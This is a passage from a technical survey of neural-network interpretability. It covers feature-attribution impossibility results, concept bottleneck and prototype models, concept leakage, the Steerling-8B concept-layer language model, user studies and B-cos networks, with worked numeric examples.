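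Rudin's practical conclusion is harder to dismiss, because if someone found an exact rewriting of a network that people could read, the network's owner could use the rewriting and discard the network. Rudin would say that the original model had already been interpretable. The network might still be worth keeping if it ran faster, and people might need the rewriting to explain decisions the network had already made. But an exact rewriting that people cannot read, such as a tree with $2^{64}$ leaves, does not help anyone decide whether to trust the network.

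A network can also fall between these cases, readable for one input but not as a whole. A path through a decision tree can be exact for one loan applicant and for everyone in the same region, even if nobody could read the full tree. Rudin's argument is mostly about explaining a whole model, so it does not rule this out. How useful the path is depends on the size of the region and the number of features.

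Rudin also objects that an approximate explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust it for any of them. Exact rewritings avoid this problem. Running only the active subcomponents of a language model still introduces error, but researchers can measure that error on each input by also running the full model.

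Rudin's alternative is to build a readable model from the start, which works only if the model is accurate enough. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict re-arrest, but Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Both examples use data with meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but argues that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

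### Attributions that add up but mislead

An explanation can also be exact about a total and still fail to answer the user's question. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number that is supposed to show its effect on the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions $\phi_j$ always add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline inputs, written $\mu$:

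$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Its output is 3 at the baseline, falls to 0.8 when the feature is 0.8, then rises, reaching 1 at the input and continuing upwards. Completeness makes the attribution $1-3=-2$, although raising the feature would raise the output. A second model might behave identically near the input but output −1 at the baseline. Its attribution would be $1-(-1)=2$, although the correct answer to the user's question is still yes.

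Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every attribution value and every pattern of behaviour near the input, some model has both. They extend the one-feature example to many features by using models that depend only on the feature in question. Linearity then gives that feature the same attribution as in the one-feature case.

Their main theorem concerns any test that uses only the attributions to decide between two patterns of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising the second pattern in any model that has it. Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting the second pattern in any model that has the first. The theorem states that

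$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so no such test can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some baseline values lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in the specified ways near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere.

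Large enough ReLU networks with biases satisfy the second assumption. It fails for linear models, whose weights SHAP and Integrated Gradients reveal correctly, and for ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so its behaviour near an input determines its output at every point between that input and zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the gradient-times-input rewriting, although this rewriting can still mislead people about larger changes to the input.

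Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that an explanation will fail somewhere if the model is complicated enough. Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can fail in exactly the neighbourhood the user asked about. Both are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to explain accurately than the counterexamples.

The researchers looked at how often the failures occur. For one very simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they prove that the attribution at $x=1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, for baselines where $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better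 than guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

Gradients give a reliable answer for small enough changes, as the ReLU derivation would suggest. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model itself on many changed inputs and looking at the outputs. In one of their examples, which limits how quickly the model's output can change, their formula implies that five random trials would detect sensitivity to a single feature more than 90% of the time. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same detection rate takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

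When features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so retraining a model can change even a faithful ranking of its features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties) at once. A computer has checked the proof in the Lean proof language.

An attribution that is perfectly faithful to a model can still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes features that receive importance even though they have no statistical link to the target. For example, a model that predicts the weight of a parcel's contents should subtract the weight of the packaging from the total. The packaging's weight may be unrelated to the weight of the contents, but the model uses it, so an exact explanation has to include it.

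### The argument from compression

The common reply to the demand for exactness is that an explanation is useful because it is short, so it has to omit something. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is far too long and each of its parts does several things. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which the shortest description of the data is the best.

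A short description can be exact. Aytekin's tree for $y=x^2$ could be cut from 16 leaves to 5 with no loss of information, because the other 11 were unnecessary. But most functions in a large family have no exact short description, because there are only $2^k$ descriptions of $k$ bits. A trained network may be regular enough to be an exception, though nobody has found an exact description of a language model that is short enough to read.

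Parameter decomposition shortens the description of what a network does on a given token, but the full set of subcomponents may be no shorter than the original weights. In the 67-million-parameter model, each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. The roughly 10,000 working subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. A given token requires only 205 subcomponents, which contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the original matrices, but leaving out the rest introduces the error.

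Bushnaq and colleagues accept this trade-off. They say a description without the inactive parts is only "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", but keeps nearly all its predictive power and is much shorter. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's calculation is, so they warn that a short list of weights may not mean a simple calculation.

Omitting information is therefore not a fault in itself, but an explanation can omit too much. Rudin gives the example of heatmaps that show which pixels matter to an image classifier's output. For a photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Both heatmaps might be accurate, but neither helps a user understand why the classifier chose one answer over the other.

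A network can also be simplified so that its exact description is easier to read. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained image classifiers with a smoothed version of ReLU and found that their plain gradients contained less fine detail. These gradients need no smoothing afterwards, so they describe the classifier itself rather than a surrogate. However, a network with smoothed ReLU can no longer be rewritten exactly as gradient times input. For example, ReLU smoothed with noise of standard deviation 1 returns about 0.40 for an input of zero, but its gradient times that input is zero.

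## Models that predict through named concepts, prototypes or additive terms

An exact rewriting is only as readable as the network it starts from. Researchers can instead choose a readable form first and train a model in that form. Each design below ends in a step simple enough for a reader to recompute the output from the quantities shown. The designs differ in how much ordinary neural network computation comes before that step.

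### One curve per input

An additive model converts each input into a number using a separate curve, then adds the numbers:

$$f(x)=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_3(x_3)$$

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its floor area, the age of the building and the distance to a station. The constant $b$ is 300. The area curve gives +120 for 80 square metres, the age curve gives −40 for 30 years, and the distance curve gives −30 for two kilometres, so the predicted price is 350. The curves need not be straight. If the age curve rises again and gives −10 at 100 years, the predicted price of the same flat in a century-old building is 380. Changing the age from 30 to 100 years adds 30 to the prediction for every flat, whatever its size or distance from a station.

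In a neural additive model, a small network computes each curve. Nobody has to read the network's weights to understand the curve, because it is a function of one number and a plot shows all of it.

An additive model with one term per input does not let inputs interact, so it cannot represent the earlier "not good" example exactly. Designers can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs and plot each one as a heatmap. The inputs also have to mean something individually, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel would show that pixel's effect exactly but would not help anyone understand the prediction.

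An exact curve can still mislead people about the world. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of deaths from pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, apparently because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous, but the asthma term was visible, so the researchers could find and remove it.

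### Concepts first, then the label

A concept bottleneck model for images uses a neural network $g$ to predict concepts that people have chosen, then a function $f$ to predict the label from those concepts alone. Its output for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$. Unlike CBM-zero, which changes the coordinates of a trained classifier, this design needs training images that people have annotated with both concepts and labels.

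The idea is older than deep learning, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts and $g$ to the images, so the two parts meet only when the model is used.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts, which lets $f$ adapt to the errors of $g$.
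- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the label plus a constant $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray errors in the table are root mean square errors. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear models fitted to its activations.

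| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

In these 2020 experiments, the bottleneck cost nothing on X-rays and between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on birds.

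The step from concepts to label is exact. For birds, it is a single linear layer, so a user can list how much each attribute adds to a species' score. For X-rays, it is a small three-layer network, which a user can run but not easily interpret. $g$ remains opaque, so a radiologist can see how the value for bone spurs affected the grade, but not how $g$ computed that value.

If the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, the radiologist can also correct its value to "absent" and rerun $f$ to get a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy, although they simulated them with stored labels instead of asking people.

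The bird results have another weakness. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers used majority votes to give every training photograph of a species the same attributes. A photograph is therefore labelled with a wing colour even if the wing is hidden. A network can get the attributes right by first recognising the species and then predicting the attributes assigned to it. The explanation, which presents the species as inferred from the attributes, would then reverse the order in which the network worked.

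### Comparing parts with stored examples

A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images, so it needs no concept labels. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019).

ProtoPNet first uses an ordinary convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch. Every class has several prototypes, and training sets each prototype equal to the vector of a real patch from a training image of that class. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new image and converts the squared distance $d^2$ into a similarity:

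$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the similarities. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. Two prototypes at these distances, each with a weight of 1, add 3.09 to the score.

The user sees the exact matching patches, similarities and sum. But the network that produces the vectors is opaque, and two patches with similar vectors need not look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). They made small deliberate changes to photographs that caused ProtoPNet to match patches that do not resemble each other. JPEG compression could also distort the matches. The arithmetic was still correct in these cases, but the explanation that one patch looked like the other was false.

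A milder form of the same mismatch can occur with ordinary photographs. In *HIVE*, a 2022 study of explanations for image classifiers, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the image patch that a model had matched with it. People's ratings often disagreed with the models' similarity scores.

### Weights that depend on the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining networks in 2018. One network computes concepts $h_k(x)$, another computes a weight $\theta_k(x)$ for each concept, and the prediction is

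$$f(x)=\sum_k\theta_k(x)\,h_k(x)$$

If an image has concept values of 2 and 1, and the weights for that image are 1.5 and −1, the contributions are 3 and −1 and the output is 2. This calculation is exact, but the two networks that produce the concept values and the weights are opaque.

Without further constraints, this form guarantees very little. If the model's only concept always equals 1, the prediction is just the weight, which is the output of an ordinary network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalised the model for departing from a linear function of its concepts near each input. Computing the penalty requires the slope of every concept with respect to every pixel. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, left self-explaining networks out of their comparisons because this takes too much computation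 for large images.

These models learn their concepts without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. Parekh and colleagues' system, VisCoIN, connects the concepts to a pretrained image generator, so a user can turn one concept up and watch the picture change. Its linear classifier, which takes the concepts as input, was 79.4% accurate on birds and 79.9% on car models, compared with 80.6% and 82.3% for the ordinary network underneath. Some concepts changed more than one feature of the picture; for example, turning up a concept that the researchers named "eye squint" also added beards to faces.

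To test whether the concepts matter, Parekh and colleagues set the most relevant ones to zero, regenerated the image and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On birds, the median fall was 0.251 for VisCoIN and 0.034 for the same number of random concepts. For FLINT, the earlier system that trains a classifier and explainer together, it was 0.004. But the test can detect only changes that each system's decoder can reproduce in the image. FLINT's class scores are weighted sums of its concepts, so the small fall may mean that its decoder reproduced those concepts badly.

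### When a value means more than its name

In all the designs that use concepts, the output depends on numbers that the user interprets by their concept names. Leakage occurs when a number carries information that its concept name does not cover.

Suppose a model has one concept, "red beak", and has to distinguish two species that both have red beaks. The concept is present in every photograph, so knowing that it is present doesn't help tell the species apart. But the network could output 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second. Both values are above 0.5, so the model always predicts the concept correctly. If the label's score is 10 times the value minus 8, the first species scores 1 and the second scores −1, and the model classifies every bird correctly.

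The explanation is lossless in the sense that anyone can recompute the score from the concept value. But it is misleading, because every bird has a red beak and redness therefore does not distinguish the species. If someone corrects the concept value to 1 for all the birds, every score becomes 2 and the model assigns every bird to the first species. If the two species are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

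Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether models for the knee X-ray task used information beyond the named concepts. They trained models that each had only one of the ten clinical concepts, and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of that concept. A model that used only the concept should do about as well as the oracle.

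With only the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the independently trained model's was 0.79. The jointly trained model's error was 0.44, even though its whole explanation was that one clinical feature. This was almost the same as its error with all ten concepts (0.42) and as the error of an ordinary network with no bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Joint training had a lower error than the oracle for each of the ten concepts. Sequential training stayed much closer to the oracle, with an error of 0.75 for the tenth concept.

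The oracle's error was only 0.16 when it was given all ten true concepts, so together they predict the grade well. The full models did worse mainly because they predicted the concepts imperfectly. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended, although their results for joint training depend on $\lambda$. They also found that heatmaps for concepts such as "leg colour" missed the bird's legs even with independent training, though they suspect that the heatmap methods may be partly responsible.

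### Penalising the extra information

Leakage happens because of the training objective. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the objective rewards each unit for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In principle, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

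Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared distance between a unit's value and a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example, the penalty would pull the values for both species towards 3, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 would disappear. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs any small differences that remain.

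To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant facts about each image off the concept list. They then measured how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, penalised |
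|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (a robot arm with objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the concepts carry little information about the answer, and nearly all the accuracy had come from leaked information. Another type of model, which passes on only yes-or-no concept values, scored 24.2% and 29.7% on them, which seems to be about as much accuracy as the concepts can provide. On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little leakage. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on the three photograph datasets, so high concept accuracy is no evidence that a model is free of leakage.

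A second remedy seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the mutual information between the image and the concept layer, which measures how much the concept values reveal about the image. For a jointly trained model on birds, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, a set of photographs of varied objects, it rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.6%. Results on animals were mixed, and accuracy fell slightly for several models.

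Leakage also fell, though much more on one measure than on the other. For the same bird model, a score for leakage within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0, while a score for leakage spread across the whole set fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. Removing the most informative half of the concepts raised the score for individual concepts to 16.3 without the penalty and about 13.2 with it.

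It is doubtful that the penalty works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues found that standard concept bottleneck models sometimes retained less information about the image than the penalised ones, and they suggest that the standard models discard useful information along with the rest. Their tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive. The gains in accuracy may come partly from better training. They don't contradict Almudévar and colleagues' point that removing all the leaked information must reduce accuracy if the concepts are incomplete.

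### Explanations that come before the prediction

One way to avoid misnamed concepts is not to learn any. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, ask for three things: the model must compute the explanation before the prediction, it must get from one to the other by a simple operation, and the features in the explanation must have an unambiguous meaning. Their networks, called PiNets, have the form

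$$y=a+\sum_j\pi_j(x)\,z_j$$

This model resembles a self-explaining network, but each $z_j$ is a feature the designer has fixed, such as the brightness of a pixel. An encoder and a decoder compute the weights $\pi_j(x)$, which form a map over the image. The map determines the output, so it cannot be an explanation made up afterwards.

An explanation built into a model can still be uninformative. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks were highly accurate but their maps looked random. A network that has already detected a triangle can put large weights on any bright pixels, and the sum will still give the right answer. Jethani and colleagues found the same behavior in explainers that pick out parts of the input, but here it occurs in the model's last layer.

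When the decoder mirrored the encoder's structure, the maps highlighted the triangles, even though the networks were trained without the triangles' locations. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data made detection close to perfect once the researchers applied a suitable threshold. The researchers also multiplied each image by its map and ran the network on the result. Accuracy fell sharply for the poor decoder and least for averages of ten PiNets, which are still PiNets because averaging keeps the sum linear.

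A more detailed target also helped. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to predict only how much of each satellite image was flooded. Its map found 80% of the flooded area, compared with 90% for a network trained on hand-drawn maps. The guarantee in all these experiments covers the final sum, but whether a person could make sense of the map depended on the decoder and the task.

### Language models with a concept layer

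No short list of concepts could cover everything a language model writes about, so designers have added unlabelled channels alongside the named concepts, as in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with about 33,000 "known" concepts, which had labels during training, and about 100,000 "discovered" ones, which it learned without labels. The model is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing one token at a time.

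The concept layer sits between the Transformer and the final step. It splits the Transformer's activation $h$ into a weighted sum of known concept directions $\hat k$, a weighted sum of discovered ones $\hat u$, and a residual $\varepsilon$. If $W_y$ is the weight vector for token $y$, the token's score is

$$\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The residual is what remains after subtracting the first two parts from $h$, so the three parts sum to $h$ by definition, just as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and error sum to its input. The difference is that the concept directions are trained together with the rest of the model, and training randomly drops the residual so that the model learns not to rely on it.

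Guide Labs reported in February 2026 that the two kinds of concept supplied over 84% of the contribution to token scores on held-out text. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives 87.6%, below the 91.9% predicted from the trend in smaller models. Both figures include the discovered concepts, so the share from concepts named in advance is lower.

The share also uses absolute values, which can make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 9 out of 10, or 90%, but the score is 2, and half of that comes from the residual. Deleting the residual is a more direct test, and Guide Labs found that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

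The names are also uncertain. An automated pipeline produced the known concepts by tagging millions of documents and merging the tags. Guide Labs showed nine people words associated with 100 of these concepts, without the names. The participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. On a smaller sample, people rated the pipeline's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Discovered concepts are named only after training. Examples of discovered concepts in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters.

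Leakage can occur here too. Guide Labs gives the example of a value named "sports" that also encodes gender. The value's calculated contribution would still be right, but its name would describe only part of what it encodes. To discourage leakage, training at first uses the correct concept values in place of the predicted ones, then does so less often as it continues.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. To compare more closely, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the layer. Loss fell slightly faster with added compute when the layer was present, partly because the layer's fixed size puts very small models at a greater disadvantage. It makes up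 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but 4% in Steerling-8B. The models without the layer were trained with at most about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's compute, so the estimate of the layer's effect at full size is an extrapolation.

Guide Labs says its guarantee covers specific questions about attribution and does not make the whole model understandable. The Transformer that computes $h$ contains most of the parameters, and the concept layer does not explain how the Transformer works.

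### What people do with transparent models

An exact explanation helps users only if they can act on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's weights.

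People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause. The model was fully transparent and had at most eight terms, so people may have even more trouble with the 112 attributes in the bird model.

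Experts can also misunderstand these tools. Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used additive models and SHAP. They reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that many trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe the plots. In the *HIVE* study, explanations from prototype networks and other methods made people more likely to trust predictions, even wrong ones.

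*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) tested people on concept explanations of different lengths and put the practical limit at 32 concepts. Shortening the list to suit the reader makes it less complete, which makes leakage more likely in a jointly trained model.

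## Networks that are linear for each input, with concepts inside the forward pass

The models in the previous section end in an exact sum, but an ordinary network still computes the numbers that go into that sum. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele changed the network's units so that, for any one image, the whole network amounts to a single matrix multiplication (*B-cos Networks*, 2022). Researchers later placed a sparse autoencoder (SAE) inside such a network, which lets them trace each class score to concepts and each concept to pixels.

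### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, computes the same kind of sum, and then shrinks it if the input and the weights point in different directions:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat w$ is the scaled weight vector, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer chooses the exponent $B$. With $B=1$, the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum.

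For example, suppose a unit with $B=2$ and weights $(0.6,0.8)$ receives the input $(4,3)$, which has length 5. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is $4.8/5=0.96$, so the output is $4.8\times0.96=4.608$. This is the same as multiplying the inputs by 0.576 and 0.768, which are the weights times 0.96, and adding the results. Each input therefore contributes 2.304.

An input of the same length that points in a different direction from the weights can get a much lower output. For $(5,0)$, the sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Among inputs of length 5, only $(3,4)$ points in exactly the same direction as the weights, and it gets the highest possible output, 5. Because the cosine changes with the input, the unit is nonlinear whenever $B$ is above 1, so the network doesn't need ReLUs.

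### One matrix for each input

For a given input, every unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and its own cosine factor. If $\tilde W_\ell$ contains these scaled weights for layer $\ell$, the network's output is

$$f(x)=\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_2\,\tilde W_1\,x=M(x)\,x$$

Suppose the first layer contains the unit above and another with weights $(1,0)$. For the input $(4,3)$, this other unit returns 3.2. A unit in the second layer with weights $(0.6,0.8)$ then receives $(4.608,3.2)$ and returns about 5.05. Multiplying the two layers' scaled weights together gives $M(x)=(0.935,0.437)$. The original inputs contribute 3.74 and 1.31, which add up to 5.05.

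*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends this to normalisation and attention layers. An attention layer also multiplies its input by a matrix once the attention pattern is known. The researchers removed the biases because a bias can determine the prediction without appearing in any pixel's contribution. In some small test networks that kept their biases, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the top two classes.

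In vision transformers, the pixel contributions do not quite add up to the score. These models add a learned vector to each image patch to mark its position, and part of the score comes from those vectors.

### How this differs from the gradient formula

Gradient times input is also exact for a ReLU network without biases, but the gradient is grainy, whereas training makes the B-cos matrix easier to read. A B-cos unit can produce a high output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, so the network can give a class a high score only if the weights in every layer align with that layer's input. The training loss is lower when the correct class scores high, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

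The researchers can then display a class's row of $M(x)$ as a colour picture, in which the object is often recognisable. To make this possible, they describe each pixel by six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of these. With only three numbers, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute to a score.

The B-cos matrix differs from the gradient because a small change in the input also changes the cosines. For the single unit at $(4,3)$, the scaled weights are $(0.576,0.768)$, whereas the gradient is about $(0.415,0.983)$. Multiplying either one by the input gives contributions that add up exactly to the output of 4.608, but the scaled weights divide it into two equal parts and the gradient divides it into about 1.66 and 2.95. The scaled weights describe the multiplication the unit performed, while the gradient describes how its output would respond to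 a small change in the input. A B-cos explanation therefore doesn't show what would happen if a pixel became slightly brighter.

### Readability and accuracy

Raising $B$ increases the pressure on the weights to align but lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% with $B=1.25$ to 92.4% with $B=2.5$, while the explanations located objects better.

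To measure this, Böhle and colleagues combined photographs of different classes into a grid and calculated what share of the positive contribution to each class came from the correct photograph. Random contributions would score about 11% on the three-by-three grids used for most networks and 25% on the two-by-two grids used for vision transformers. The table compares B-cos explanations with Integrated Gradients applied to the ordinary version of each network. The accuracies are for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

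| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Location score, Integrated Gradients | Location score, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 26.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 79.5% | 27.6% | 86.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 23.0% | 92.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 23.1% | 69.6% |
| Small vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 75.7% | 74.5% | 41.5% | 87.4% |
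| Tiny vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 39.8% | 69.8% |

Accuracy fell slightly for the two older architectures and substantially for ConvNeXt and the smallest transformer. The location test shows that the contributions come from the right part of the picture, but it doesn't show which property of that part the network used.

An exact explanation can also reveal that a network has found an odd way to do its task. Some B-cos networks without bias terms used the edges of the image, which are always present, to add a large positive amount to every class's score, and then used the object to subtract from the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations showed this correctly, so they highlighted the edges of every image. The highlights moved back to the object once the training targets no longer required strongly negative scores for the wrong classes.

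The original B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) reduced the training needed by converting pretrained networks into B-cos networks. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, and often more accurate.

### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos text classifiers with $B=1.5$. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews it fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, but extra pretraining after the conversion raised it to 91.8%.

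On news topics, removing the words that B-cos explanations ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in its answer by an average of 64.2 points, compared with 52.2 for the best explanation method applied to ordinary BERT. Part of that difference comes from the model rather than the explanation method. LIME also scored higher on the B-cos version of BERT (58.0) than on ordinary BERT (45.0), probably because the B-cos model relies on fewer words.

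Relying on fewer words can make a classifier worse. In the hate speech data, 49.0% of the test posts containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 52.9% of them, the B-cos model with $B=1.5$ to 56.9%, and a B-cos model with $B=2.5$ to 73.5%. The explanations make it easier to notice when a model relies on a word like this, but the pressure to align weights with inputs also strengthened that reliance. These experiments cover only classifiers, not models that generate text.

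### Putting concepts inside the network

A B-cos explanation shows which pixels contributed to a score, but not what those pixels depict. *COMIX* (2025) and other systems therefore combine B-cos networks with prototypes. *COMIX* relies on the same collapse into a single matrix. *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces; Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of prototypes.

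The model combines a pretrained B-cos network, whose weights are left unchanged, with an SAE trained to reconstruct the activations of one layer. The SAE stays in the network permanently, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction. It has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share, and usually activates 16 or 32 of them at each position in the image.

Let $h$ be the activation at one position. The encoder uses direction $e_k$ to detect concept $k$, and the decoder uses direction $d_k$ to write it. The amount of concept $k$ is $z_k=e_k\cdot h$ if the concept is active and zero otherwise. The reconstruction is $\hat h=\sum_k z_k d_k$.

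The later layers are B-cos layers, so for this input they compute the score of class $c$ as $m_c\cdot\hat h$, where $m_c$ is a row of their combined matrix. Substituting the reconstruction gives

$$y_c=m_c\cdot\sum_k z_k d_k=\sum_k z_k\,(m_c\cdot d_k)$$

Each term in the last sum is one concept's contribution to the score. For a whole image, the contributions from all positions are added in the same way.

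The earlier layers are also B-cos layers, so they compute the activation as $h=A(x)\,x$, where $x$ is the image. For an active concept,

$$z_k=e_k\cdot A(x)\,x=\sum_j\big(e_k^\top A(x)\big)_j\,x_j$$

and each term is one pixel value's contribution to the concept. Both sums depend on the SAE having no biases. An encoder bias would add an amount to the concept that comes from no pixel, and a decoder bias would add an amount to the score that comes from no concept.

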